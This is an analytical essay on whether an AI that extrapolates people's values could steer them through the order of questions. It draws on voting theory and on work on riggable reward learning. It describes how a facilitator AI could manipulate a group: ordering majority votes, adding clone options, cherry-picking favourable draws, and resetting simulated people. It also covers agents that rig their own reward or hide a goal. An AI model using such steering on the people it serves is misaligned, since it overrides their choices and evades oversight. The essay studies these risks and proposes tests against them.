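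Success with the cycle would show little, because the facilitator only has to put its target to the vote last. A more informative experiment would pay each person according to how close the group's choice is to their own ideal point on a plane, without telling the AI where those points are. The AI would have to work out people's preferences from their answers and then find a series of majority votes that leads to its target. With a triangle like that of Ana, Ben and Carla, a perfect facilitator could lead the group 6.9 units from the centre in four votes. Comparing this with the distance the AI achieved would show how much its lack of information and people's reluctance to accept small gains reduce its power.

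The experimenter could then let some groups talk among themselves and let others call a vote to return to the starting point. If the chocolate pizza study and Feld and colleagues are right, both changes should weaken the facilitator considerably.

Payments make such a test clean, but they also remove the difficulty of value questions, because participants know they want the outcome that earns them more. People deciding how much to set aside for future generations often don't know what they want, and the AI's questions may help form their opinion. With real values, the experimenter would also have to ask other people the same questions in different orders, to tell whether the facilitator had exploited the participants' preferences or changed them.

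## From a committee chair to an extrapolating AI

McKelvey proved his theorem about committees. It carries over to an AI that works out people's values only under five premises:

1. The people whose values the AI consults differ on several issues at once, and their majority preferences form cycles.
2. The AI puts options to them two at a time, and the winner of each vote becomes the new default.
3. The AI chooses the questions and can predict the answers.
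4. People answer each question on its own merits and ignore where it may lead.
5. The AI can ask as many questions as it likes, and people act on very small differences.

If all five conditions hold, the proof applies unchanged and the AI can lead people to almost any result. A human chair rarely satisfies the last three, which is one reason many political scientists stopped worrying about chaos in committees. An AI might satisfy them, especially if it puts its questions to simulated people. Whether the first two hold depends on what people's values look like after reflection and on how developers design the process.

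### Disagreement after reflection

Yudkowsky hopes that reflection would remove much of the disagreement. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that what a person means by "right" is a huge computation in her brain, which includes her values and the arguments that would change them if she heard them. Since evolution gave all humans similar minds, he expects these computations to overlap a great deal, and he doubts we can be certain that any present disagreement is beyond resolving.

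If everyone ended up with the same ideal point, there would be no cycles and the facilitator would have no power. Partial agreement helps less. Suppose reflection moved Ana, Ben and Carla halfway towards the centre of their triangle. Every distance would halve, including the yolk's radius, so four votes could take them only 3.5 units from the centre instead of 6.9. But their ideal points would be 1 unit from the centre instead of 2, so the outcome would be just as extreme relative to their views.

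Reflection might also gather people into a few camps. One commenter on the essay supposes that it leads people to the two moral outlooks described by the linguist George Lakoff. With two camps of different sizes, the larger has a majority and its ideal point is unbeaten. Three camps, each with less than half the population, could recreate the three-cornered population that Tovey warned about, in which a large population gives no protection. A facilitator could therefore have more power over people who have reflected than over people whose views are still scattered.

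### Defaults that replace each other

Yudkowsky's proposal calls for strong agreement among people whose wishes are neither self-contradictory nor unpredictable, and nothing in it requires votes between two options. Arbital suggests several ways to help the person with circular tastes in pizza without running a series of comparisons. One could see which topping she picks when all three are on offer, measure how much she enjoys each, or leave the choice to her and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. One could also explain that her preferences are circular and ask what she wants done about it. If her answer varies wildly with how this is explained, Arbital recommends using one of the other three methods.

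Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* argues that the difficulty comes from collecting only rankings, and that an AI that reads people's opinions directly could also use the strength of their preferences. That would remove the cycles, though the AI would need a scale for comparing Ana's strong preference with Carla's.

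So the second premise is the easiest of the five to reject, because it is a design choice and developers could choose differently. But two features of extrapolation could make it true without anyone planning it.

A person who reflects for a long time changes her mind in steps, judging each new argument from the view the last one left her with. Her current view acts as the default, which the next argument either replaces or leaves in place.

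The AI may also replace its own method. Yudkowsky wants the first version to work out what version people would prefer and rewrite itself to match. In an early draft of his rules, larger changes needed broader agreement. By the time he published the essay, he thought that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the first version entirely, because otherwise people would find it too hard to escape the programmers' initial attempt. Each version would then need approval only from the version before it. Approval at each step did not protect Ana, Ben and Carla, who passed each of their four steps by majority and still arrived somewhere that all three thought worse than the start.

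An important difference is that the voters' preferences never changed, whereas reflection changes people, who may sincerely like where they end up. Their earlier selves may still object. A commenter called TGGP wrote that if a computer proved he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing all the arguments, he would not defer to the version of himself that had heard them: "He's not in charge, I am."

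Arbital describes a check that resembles a final vote on the outcome. After the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, it extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors alone and lets them accept or reject the result as a whole. This would stop a long series of steps from ending in an outcome the contributors find horrible. But these voters are also extrapolated, probably by the same AI, so this check would not satisfy TGGP.

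### Rehearsing the questions

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. One concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. In one sense the first agent has all the power, because it decides what to build, but in another sense the successor does, because it is so much more intelligent. The successor has to learn the goals of the first agent, which from its point of view is "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology" (the categories used to describe the world).

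An adult who asks a toddler what she wants for lunch faces a milder version of this problem. An open question may get no usable answer, but offering soup or pasta rules out everything else. The adult can't avoid influencing the choice, even if he wants her to make it herself.

Demski and Garrabrant also contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind, so he can work out what every sequence of button presses would do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and that world is bigger than she is.

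A human chair is in Emmy's position. She has one meeting, she cannot know exactly how the members will vote, and they can watch what she does. An AI with an accurate model of those members would be more like Alexei, at least within the model. It could try a question on the model, look at the answers, and start again with a different question.

Predicting people's answers could take far less time than asking for them. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs. If people spent ten seconds on each pair, each person would need about 173 eight-hour days to answer them all. If an AI needed a thousandth of a second to predict one answer, a hundred processors could predict a thousand people's answers to every pair in less than an hour and a half. Once the majority's preference on every pair is known, a computer can quickly find the shortest chain of votes to any reachable option.

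The AI's predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts each vote correctly 90% of the time and needs 15 votes in a row to go its way. The plan works only 21% of the time, which would discourage a chair with one meeting. But if the simulated answers vary from run to run, an AI that can restart the simulation would succeed in about five attempts on average, and it could discard the failures.

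An AI that could perfectly predict people's answers would not need to ask them. Its agenda would be the order in which it ran its calculations. People might not be able to see that order, whereas the members of the flying club could read the agenda that Plott and Levine had shaped.

### People who forget

The commenter on Arrow's theorem adds that strategic voting is not an issue either, because an AI extrapolating people would be "reading off their opinions". The commenter meant this as reassurance, since nobody could distort the result with a false answer. But McKelvey's facilitator needs sincere voters. A facilitator reached its ideal point at (0, 5) when voters answered sincerely, but stopped well short of it when they looked ahead.

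Honest developers would also have a good reason to make simulated people forget. If the AI restored each simulated person to the same state before every question, order effects like the one in the reporters survey would disappear, and each answer would depend only on the two options. However, resetting them would produce the conditions of the theorem: fixed preferences, one question at a time, and nobody able to remember that the group had been better off at the start.

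Yudkowsky, though, wants the AI to extrapolate people who have grown up together, which people who forget everything cannot do. According to Arbital, the extrapolated people would know everything the AI knows. That would include McKelvey's theorem and the AI's own list of questions. They could see what outcome the questions were leading to and insist on comparing it with the starting point.

This is the best objection to the fourth premise, and it works for people at the end of the process but not for those at the beginning, who know no more than we do. If the early questions determine what they learn and who they become, a facilitator could have most of its influence before anyone was wise enough to notice.

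### Small differences and large populations

People's reluctance to act on tiny gains can protect the middle of a group, but a program that scores options will act on any gain, however small, unless someone designs it not to. If it scores one option 7.00001 and another 7.00000, it picks the first.

Developers might even design the extrapolation to remove the reluctance, because habit, boredom and giving the status quo the benefit of the doubt all look like shortcomings that a person might overcome if she thought faster and knew more. Doing so would also remove one of the group's main defences.

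However, humanity is very large, and large groups with a common centre have small yolks. The 2,001 simulated voters on the 10-by-10 square had a yolk radius of 0.10. If the radius kept shrinking with the square root of the number of people, it would be about 0.00005 for eight billion, and leading them from the centre to the edge of the square would take at least 50,000 votes. The simulated radii shrink a little more slowly than that, which would put the minimum nearer 17,000. Both figures are extrapolated over six orders of magnitude, so they show only the rough scale.

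No human chair could hold so many votes, but an AI could hold them in simulation. A more serious obstacle is how small the differences are. If the side of the square stands for everything from 0% to 100% of an AI's resources, 0.00005 units is 0.0005 percentage points. Nobody could lead this population away from its centre if people saw no difference between setting aside 10% for posterity and setting aside 10.0005%. The facilitator would also need to know, with comparable precision, how people's views balance.

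This protection can be lost if the AI saves effort by consulting fewer people. With a representative panel of 25 instead of all eight billion, the typical radius is 0.66 and the minimum falls to four votes. If the AI also picks the panel, it could pick three people as far apart as Ana, Ben and Carla. A large population therefore limits the AI only if it counts everyone or uses a large sample that it did not choose.

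### Arguments in a different order

So far the simulated people have had fixed values. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* makes the stronger claim that a person arguing about morality is trying to approximate what she would believe if she knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Marcello Herreshoff objected in the comments that this thinking might not lead to a single conclusion. Which arguments she came to trust could depend on the order in which she heard them or on her mood at the time. When parts of her mind disagreed, the one that prevailed might depend on whether she had just drunk a cup of coffee.

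He asked what an AI should do if there were several basins of attraction. A basin is a set of starting views that all lead to the same end point. He also asked what would happen if there were no basins and a person's views kept moving.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI should act where coherence exists and not elsewhere. Earlier in the discussion, he had suggested extrapolating a single person into a range of outcomes and looking for what the outcomes have in common. This amounts to running the reflection in many orders and trusting only the conclusions that come out the same in all of them.

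The test works well against a facilitator only if the facilitator does not choose the orders. The three principles can come up in six orders, and two of the six lead to each result. Two orders drawn at random give the same result only a third of the time, so after a few draws the AI would almost certainly discover that the group has no settled answer. An AI that chose which orders to compare could pick the two that put equality against posterity first. Both end with freedom, so the AI could truthfully report that they agree.

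Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted there was much coherence to find. He asked what fraction of possible computations give the same answer regardless of the order of their inputs, and why anyone should expect human morality to be one of them. The experiments with boxcars support his doubt, at least for quick judgments. He thought Yudkowsky should not build such an AI unless he expected coherence, or at least had a plan in case the AI stopped without an answer.

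Yudkowsky's 2004 essay includes such a plan for a young AI. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. Arbital adds that if no wishes cohere anywhere, the developers have probably picked a silly definition of volition and should think again. It warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the first one to pass would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see. The same warning applies to trying a dozen orders until one produces agreement.

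Leaving a question alone is not always neutral. One commenter asked whether "not act" is a meaningful option for a singleton, a single agent that controls the whole world. People can choose their own pizza toppings without the AI, but if it declines to decide how much to set aside for posterity, present practice continues as if the AI had chosen it.

The case of options on a plane is more hopeful than Dai's doubts suggest. Majority votes in a random order don't settle on any one point, but they nearly always end near the middle, so they consistently avoid extreme outcomes. That fits a rule in the 2004 essay, under which an AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, a person's distant future self probably places a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. This gives the AI good reason to stop anyone from destroying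 existing cheesecakes, but little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. An AI that followed this rule could refuse extreme outcomes without claiming to know the best one.

Dai's other doubt, that different orders might all lead to the same terrible conclusion, is harder to answer. He wrote that evolution did not prepare human minds to hear every possible moral argument, so the conclusion they converge on could be an accident, and horrifying to us now. When someone suggested that most people wouldn't want to be turned into paperclips, Dai replied that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want it. He added that humans have invented all the moral arguments so far and aren't very inventive, yet there is already a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

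He also imagined a hostile AI that crafts an argument to convert someone to a particular morality and make her ignore any argument against it. This goes beyond agenda control because the AI is persuading people. But if hearing one argument early makes people ignore others, a facilitator could exploit the same weakness just by deciding which existing arguments come first.

### A drawn order and a chosen one

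About a decade after this exchange, the commenter orthonormal accepted most of Herreshoff's objection but argued that it matters less than it seems. He considered a class of procedures for finding out what people would want. In his example, an AI simulates a thousand copies of the researcher Paul Christiano, who live together in comfort, never die, and discuss what to do with the universe. Once a large supermajority supports a plan, the AI carries it out. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different plans. Even so, orthonormal would consider it "a pretty good outcome overall" if a genuinely random draw from this class decided the future, as long as whoever ran the procedure ran it honestly. He added that there may be many acceptable answers, but that this does not make paperclips as good an answer as any.

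Arbital takes a similar view in a small example. Two people want juice, but you can bring only one kind, and no kind suits them both. You then find a kind that one of them likes and the other can tolerate, and flip a coin to decide whose preference wins.

The reply is convincing within its limits. A random order of the three principles would give Ana, Ben and Carla each a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, and nobody could complain of having been steered. The worst any of them could get is their last choice of the three.

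The draw's value depends on its worst results as well as its typical ones. A 2023 Arbital note describes a different lottery, a fallback for bargaining in which one randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that this gives far too much power to anyone who would genuinely prefer to create a hell for others, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject it. His example was a hell a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If 99 of every 100 procedures in orthonormal's class led to heaven and one led to such a hell, a random draw would be slightly worse, on average, than getting nothing.

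Suppose one in a hundred procedures is bad, which is a tolerable risk. An AI that draws one procedure at random has a 1% chance of a bad outcome. If it makes several honest draws and then chooses which one to act on, the chance that it has a bad one to choose from rises quickly with the number of draws.

| Honest draws | Chance that at least one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
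| 300 | 95% |

None of these procedures involves telling the simulated people anything false. But orthonormal's argument assumes a genuinely random draw and concerns what usually happens, while an AI that chooses the order can look for rare outcomes. Random sequences of majority votes usually stay near the middle of a group, but a facilitator can pick the rare sequence that leads outward. So the argument fails when the AI chooses the order, unless every result the AI could reach is acceptable. That condition arguably holds for three reasonable principles, but not for options on a plane, where McKelvey's chains of votes can reach nearly every point.

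A random draw also leaves the AI other choices. One reply to Herreshoff proposed weighting each basin by the proportion of starting points and orders of arguments that lead to it. The three principles would then get equal weight. But the AI could list several slightly different versions of freedom, each of which beats equality and loses to posterity, before drawing the order at random.

| Versions of freedom on the list | Freedom wins | Equality wins | Posterity wins |
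|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 | 42% | 8% | 49% |

Each extra version of freedom adds an option that posterity beats and that beats equality, so it raises posterity's chances and lowers equality's. An AI that favoured posterity could therefore add more versions of freedom, and anyone who checked the draw would still find it fair.

The thousand copies of Christiano seem to avoid this problem because they would choose their own questions. They would also start with identical values, so nobody could exploit differences between them until their values diverged. But the AI acts on the first plan that wins a large supermajority, and several plans might be able to win one against continuing to talk, so the AI would act on whichever of these came up first. If the AI running the simulation also supplied the copies with information, it could influence which plan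 that was. The word "honestly" in orthonormal's condition has to exclude this as well.

### Power without a motive

The five premises do not require the AI to prefer one result to another. Plott and Levine wanted a particular fleet of aircraft, but an AI built to discover other people's values might have no favourite, and then it would have no reason to search for the rare sequence of questions that leads to an extreme result. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if the AI had a goal of its own and the other conditions held, but it is not evidence that an AI would steer anyone.

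An AI can still change results unintentionally, as the facilitators in Parisi and colleagues' experiment seem to have done when they shifted money between charities. A facilitator that chose the questions could have a similar effect if training had left a pattern in its choices.

The way developers measure success could create such a pattern. If they reward an AI for predicting people's answers accurately, it could improve its score by avoiding questions on which people are undecided, such as what they owe to distant generations. Those questions would never come up, and present practice would continue. A cautious rule could have the same result, since Yudkowsky's AI is also meant to hold back when people's wishes are hard to predict. An AI rewarded for reaching agreement might learn to present options in whichever order usually ends discussions soonest, and that order could consistently favour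 familiar options.

Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent with a large goal often works on a smaller one, and may create a separate part of itself to pursue it. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a sub-agent that only wants to make money, and their goals then conflict. An AI that wanted only to learn people's values might likewise delegate the choice of questions to a component that wanted only quick agreement. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such components can also arise by accident when a system searches a large enough space of possible solutions, and that a component with its own goal would have a reason to appear to share the system's.

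An AI's questions could therefore do harm even if it has no hidden favourite. Comparing its results with those from question orders that someone else drew at random would be a better test than looking for a hidden favourite, because it would reveal a consistent difference whether or not anyone intended it.

A small bias in the wording of questions matters more when there are many questions. Suppose an AI asks Dana 10,000 questions about how to weigh welfare, liberty and equality, and each answer moves her position by 0.01 units in a random direction. The moves mostly cancel out, and she typically ends up about 1 unit from where she began. If the wording also pushes her 0.001 units in the same direction each time, a tenth of a normal step, she ends up about 10 units away. A voting group would resist this push better, because most proposals that could win would move it back towards the middle.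 Dana has no majority to pull her back, and each answer becomes the starting point for the next.

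## Procedures that reduce the power of order

A facilitator can exploit the order of questions only if the outcome depends on it. The facilitator could collect everyone's full ranking and apply a rule that uses every pairwise comparison, rather than putting options to people two at a time and dropping the loser. The order of the questions would then not affect the outcome, as long as people's rankings stayed the same.

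### Counting every comparison

MacAskill recommends the Borda rule for weighing moral theories. When people use it to vote, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three people rank freedom first, equality second and posterity last, while two others rank equality first, posterity second and freedom last. Equality wins with seven points, against six for freedom and two for posterity.

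| | Points if posterity is not on the list | Points if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 3 | 6 |
| Equality | 2 | 7 |
| Posterity | | 2 |

The rankings come from Feld and Grofman (1988), *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*. All five people prefer equality to posterity, so posterity cannot win, but adding it makes equality win instead of freedom. The two people who rank equality first put posterity between it and freedom, so each of them now gives equality two more points than freedom instead of one.

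Feld and Grofman explain how to do this on purpose, by adding options that lose much more heavily to the favored option than to its rival. A facilitator who wants Ana's ideal point, (0, 2), to beat present practice, (0, 0), could add (0, 3) and (0, 3.5) to the list. Ana ranks both additions above present practice, while Ben and Carla rank them last. Ana's ideal point then beats present practice by 7 points to 6, although it would lose a direct vote two to one. The facilitator needs two extra options to get this result, whereas under majority voting it needed two votes in the right order.

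Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) note in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that the Borda rule is notorious for this weakness. Feld and Grofman would use the rule only where the full set of options is clear. One way to ensure this is to include every point in the plane. There are then infinitely many options, so Feld and Grofman measure areas instead of counting. The options Ana prefers to a given point fill a circle around her ideal point, and the circle's area grows with the square of the distance between the two points. The Borda winner is the point with the smallest total area across all voters, which is the average of their ideal points. For Ana, Ben and Carla that is (0, 0), so present practice would stand.

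The facilitator would only have to ask each person for their ideal point, and the result could never lie outside the shape those points form. But people would have a reason to exaggerate. If Ana claimed her ideal was (0, 8), the average would move to (0, 2), exactly where she wants it. The facilitator could also still decide which issues to include. Suppose the three agree about overruling people's choices and differ only on posterity, for which Carla wants 5%, Ben 10% and Ana 30%. If posterity is the only issue, the Borda winner is the median, 10%. If the options also vary in overruling, it becomes the average, 15%, even though nobody disagrees about the issue the facilitator added.

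Other rules are less affected by extra options. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 share Ana's ranking of the three principles, 35 share Ben's and 25 share Carla's. Freedom beats equality 65 to 35, equality beats posterity 75 to 25, and posterity beats freedom 60 to 40. *Split Cycle* (2020) proposes a rule that ignores the narrowest win in every cycle. Here that is posterity's win over freedom, so freedom is undefeated and wins. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, also chooses freedom. It compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Freedom's chain to posterity, through equality, is rated 65, which is higher than the 60 for posterity's direct win over freedom.

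Split Cycle is independent of clones, so a facilitator gains nothing by listing ten versions of freedom if everyone ranks them next to each other. Adding (0, 3) and (0, 3.5) would not help Ana's ideal point either, because present practice beats every other option on that list and both rules always choose an option that does so. The facilitator would have to add an option that beats present practice, such as a point just short of (√3, 1). That point loses to Ana's ideal point, which loses to present practice, so the three options form a cycle. Every win in the cycle is two to one, so all three options tie, and if a lottery breaks the tie, Ana's ideal point wins a third of the time.

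Rules of this kind have drawbacks. Asking about every pair is slow, and people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a group can manipulate any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner in a particularly obvious way. It also cites a 1988 result by Hervé Moulin that, with four or more options, any such rule sometimes gives a person a better result if she stays away than if she votes honestly. An AI that used one would therefore occasionally leave someone worse off by consulting her.

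The facilitator's most important remaining power is to leave options out. But if present practice is always on the list, none of these rules can lead Ana, Ben and Carla to the point 6.9 units out, because all three would rank it below present practice.

### One issue at a time

Another approach forbids proposals that change several things at once. Kenneth Shepsle examined it in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), partly as a response to McKelvey. The group settles one issue by majority vote, then the next. The options in each vote lie along a line, so the median voter theorem applies and the median position wins.

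On posterity, Ben and Carla both want −1 and Ana wants 2, so the median is −1. On overruling people's choices, Ben wants −1.73, Ana 0 and Carla 1.73, so the median is 0. The result is (0, −1), whichever issue comes first and wherever the group starts. Order could matter again if, for example, the amount Ana wants to set aside for posterity depended on how far the group lets the AI overrule people.

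Someone also has to define the issues. The facilitator could ask how much the AI should do of overruling and providing for posterity combined, and then how far it should favor posterity at the expense of overruling. These two questions cover the same plane with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Carla is the median voter on the first and Ben on the second, and the result is (0, 0.73). So Ana, Ben and Carla set aside less for posterity than at present under one description of the issues and more under the other. In a direct vote, Ben and Carla would prefer present practice to (0, 0.73).

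Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, worked out how much power comes from choosing the issues. In their example, a university department that is hiring could first choose between junior and senior candidates and then between theorists and empiricists, or it could start with political outlook and breadth of interests. They prove that with m issues at right angles to each other, the result is always within √m yolk radii of the yolk's centre. For two issues, that is about 1.4 radii, or 0.25 units on the 10-by-10 square for the simulated groups of about a thousand people. For Ana, Ben and Carla, no choice of two issues leads further than 1 unit from the centre.

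This is a large improvement on 6.9 units, although the limit loosens as the number of issues grows. Feld and Grofman conclude that people often do better to tolerate the remaining effect than to fight over it. They add that the method always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, and that if there is none, people will probably not notice that a majority prefers something else. That suits a department better than an AI that wants to learn what people value. Voting may not settle how to define the issues either, because with three voters the possible results themselves form cycles.

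A series of fair decisions can also produce a package that most people dislike. Suppose five people each answer three unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | no | no |
| Second person | no | yes | no |
| Third person | no | no | yes |
| Fourth and fifth | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Three of the five people disagree with the majority's answers on two of the three questions, so most of the group would reject the whole package. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) shows that this cannot happen with one or two questions if people support any package that matches at least half of their answers. In the example, changing any one answer to "no" produces a package that four of the five support. A facilitator who insisted on majority support for the whole package would still have to choose which answer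 to change.

### Raising the threshold

A group can also make change harder by requiring more than half the votes to replace the status quo. According to Greenberg's *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (1979), some option is certain to be unbeaten, whatever people's views, only if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes, where m is the number of issues. If the group instead chooses among T separate options, the threshold is (T − 1)/T, which has the same form as List's threshold for linked claims. Greenberg assumes only that preferences are continuous and convex, so that a mixture of two options is never worse than both.

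In the worst case, described in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005), there is one more voter than there are issues, and the voters' ideal points form the corners of a triangle for two issues or a pyramid for three. Whatever the status quo, some proposal brings all but one of the voters closer to what they want. This is the case for Ana, Ben and Carla, so only unanimity would protect them. With ten issues, the threshold needed is above 90%, and Crès and Ünver observe that real constitutions and company charters rarely require more than about 70%.

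A much lower threshold is enough if people's views are reasonably alike. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proves that requiring a 64% majority then prevents all cycles, however many issues there are. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under broader conditions, the average voter's favourite cannot be beaten under the same rule.

The simplest case is a population whose ideal points evenly fill a region without dents or holes, such as the triangle with Ana, Ben and Carla at its corners. The average ideal point is (0, 0). A proposal just below it attracts nearly everyone in the part of the triangle below the average. The part above is a copy of the whole triangle, two-thirds as tall, so it holds 4/9 of the people and the lower part holds 5/9. No proposal can win more than 5/9 against the average. With m issues, a challenger to the average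 can win at most 1 − (m/(m + 1))^m of the vote, which stays below about 63.2%.

| Number of issues | Threshold for any views | Threshold for evenly spread views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |

The 64% rule would not protect a population divided equally among Ana's, Ben's and Carla's views, because each of the facilitator's four proposals has 66.7% support. The rule would therefore fail if reflection gathers people into a few camps, which is when they need it most.

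Supermajority thresholds also favour whatever is already in place. In the model in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, where people find voting a burden, a two-thirds rule produces the decisions that would be best if the preferences of the side it favours counted four times as much as the other side's. Kwiek (2012) shows in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* that if a committee has to keep voting until it reaches a supermajority, power moves from the median voter to more extreme ones.

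However, a bias towards the status quo is sometimes useful. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) studied a divided electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to adopt an irreversible option, and found that a voting threshold that is too low can do much more damage than one that is too high. An AI that acted on a mistaken reading of people's values could also do irreversible things, so a high threshold for such actions seems reasonable.

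The facilitator would keep some power even under unanimity if it could choose the starting point. It could not move Ana, Ben and Carla from present practice, but from the point 6.9 units out it could lead them to whichever of their ideal points it preferred. Somebody also has to set the threshold. A group could vote on it, but *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) found that there may be no threshold that the group would keep in a vote held under that same threshold.

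A supermajority threshold can be combined with a rule that removes order effects. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a version of the Schulze method in which an option can replace the status quo only by winning the required supermajority against it. If the status quo would have won without this requirement, it still wins with it.

Simple majority rule can also be stable if people let the status quo stand in close cases. In one version of the model in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025), each person votes for a proposal only if it reduces the distance to their ideal point by a certain percentage. With two issues, some option is unbeaten if everyone insists on a reduction of more than about 13.4%. For Ana, who is 2 units from present practice, that is 0.27 units, the same figure that protected the centre of the triangle earlier.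 A reduction of about 29.3% is enough for any number of people and issues.

Starting from present practice, a facilitator could take Ana, Ben and Carla the following distances from it:

| Procedure | Furthest possible result |
|---|---|
| Four simple majority votes in any order | 6.9 |
| The same with a 64% threshold | 6.9 |
| Simple majority, with present practice voted on last | just under 2 |
| One issue at a time, with the facilitator defining two issues | 1 |
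| Borda rule over the whole plane | 0 |
| Unanimity | 0 |

### Learning a fact or choosing an answer

All these rules take people's answers as fixed. If the questions change what people think, as in the reporters survey, even a rule that is fair to every pair of options will combine answers that the facilitator has already influenced. A test of the facilitator itself would have to check whether its choices changed what it found.

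*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal version of that question. It studies an agent that learns what it should aim for while it is already acting. A reward function assigns a score to everything that might happen, and the agent tries to maximize that score. A learning process turns the complete record of what the agent did and observed into probabilities for different reward functions.

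A process is riggable if the agent's choices change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Let e(h) be the average reward function after the record h, and let P(h | π) be the probability of that record if the agent follows plan π. The process is unriggable if the sum of P(h | π) e(h) over all records is the same for every plan. This must hold from every point in the process onwards.

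Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition, which requires the right reward function to depend only on facts about the world that the agent's behaviour does not change, so that asking questions only reveals those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not the reverse. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer.

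- If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable. But sometimes the parents would disagree, and then the choice of parent decides the career, so the process is influenceable.
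- If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.

The middle case can still do harm. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and rewards it for winning. Before the toss, the agent can switch the reward so that it gains by losing. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning, and the process then produces the opposite of what its designers intended.

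In a small simulation, one such agent could collect money, worth 10 points if it was meant to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it was meant to be a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither and go straight for the money. By its own estimate this earned 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1. When it knew that the mother would say "banker", it wasted a few moves going to ask her anyway, because only a recorded answer counted. The first habit is more worrying in a facilitator, which might avoid asking about posterity if the likely answer would make its task harder.

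An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest having it maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, which makes its own note useless. A facilitator could likewise aim for what people would have concluded if someone else had asked them the questions in a set order. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but somebody has to choose the set order, and the AI has to predict a conversation that never takes place. In the simulation, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

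### Two questions, two orders

The same distinctions give a practical test. Suppose a facilitator asks people about their grandchildren and about hardship today, and then asks how much an AI should set aside for future generations. Each person favours a large or a small share, and for some the choice depends on which of the first two questions they heard first.

| Grandchildren first | Hardship first | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
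|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| large | small | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| small | large | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| small | small | 50% | 25% | 0% |

An experimenter assigns people to one of the two orders at random. In group 3, everyone favours a large share under one order and nobody does under the other, so the process is riggable. The reporters survey is a milder case of this order effect. In groups 1 and 2, half the people favour a large share under either order, so comparing the two orders does not distinguish group 1 from group 2.

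To separate them, the experimenter needs a third set of people, for whom the facilitator chooses the order one person at a time. In group 1, its choice makes no difference. In group 2, a facilitator that could predict each person's reactions could get a large share from 75% of people instead of 50%, failing only with those who always favour a small one. With about 58 people in each set, the experimenter would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level.

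In group 2, the process is unriggable if the facilitator knows nothing about individuals, but riggable if it can predict each person's reactions. A procedure that passed the test with a human interviewer might therefore fail with a capable AI. The experimenter should also give the facilitator a target, because a facilitator with no reason to steer would score 50% whether or not it could do better. The best version of the test uses two copies of the facilitator with opposite targets, and the gap between their results measures how much power the procedure leaves to whoever runs it. In group 2, the results could be as far apart as 75% and 25%.

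### Random orders and repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random. On average, half the people in group 3 would then favour a large share, whatever the facilitator wanted. This makes the process unriggable with respect to order, but not uninfluenceable, because each person's conclusion now depends on a coin toss, and the 50% reflects the coin as much as the people.

If the order of the questions were drawn at random, the facilitator would still choose the options and the wording. For the draw to work, the facilitator has to commit to a list of questions before someone else draws the order, and every draw has to be recorded publicly, including any that the facilitator abandoned. A test of the draw would have to show that facilitators with opposite targets get the same results on average.

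The AI can reduce the power of order further by repeating the process in several random orders and acting only where the results agree. In group 1 every person would reach the same conclusion each time, in group 2 half would, and in group 3 nobody would. Repeating the process is easier with simulated people, because the AI can reset them between runs.

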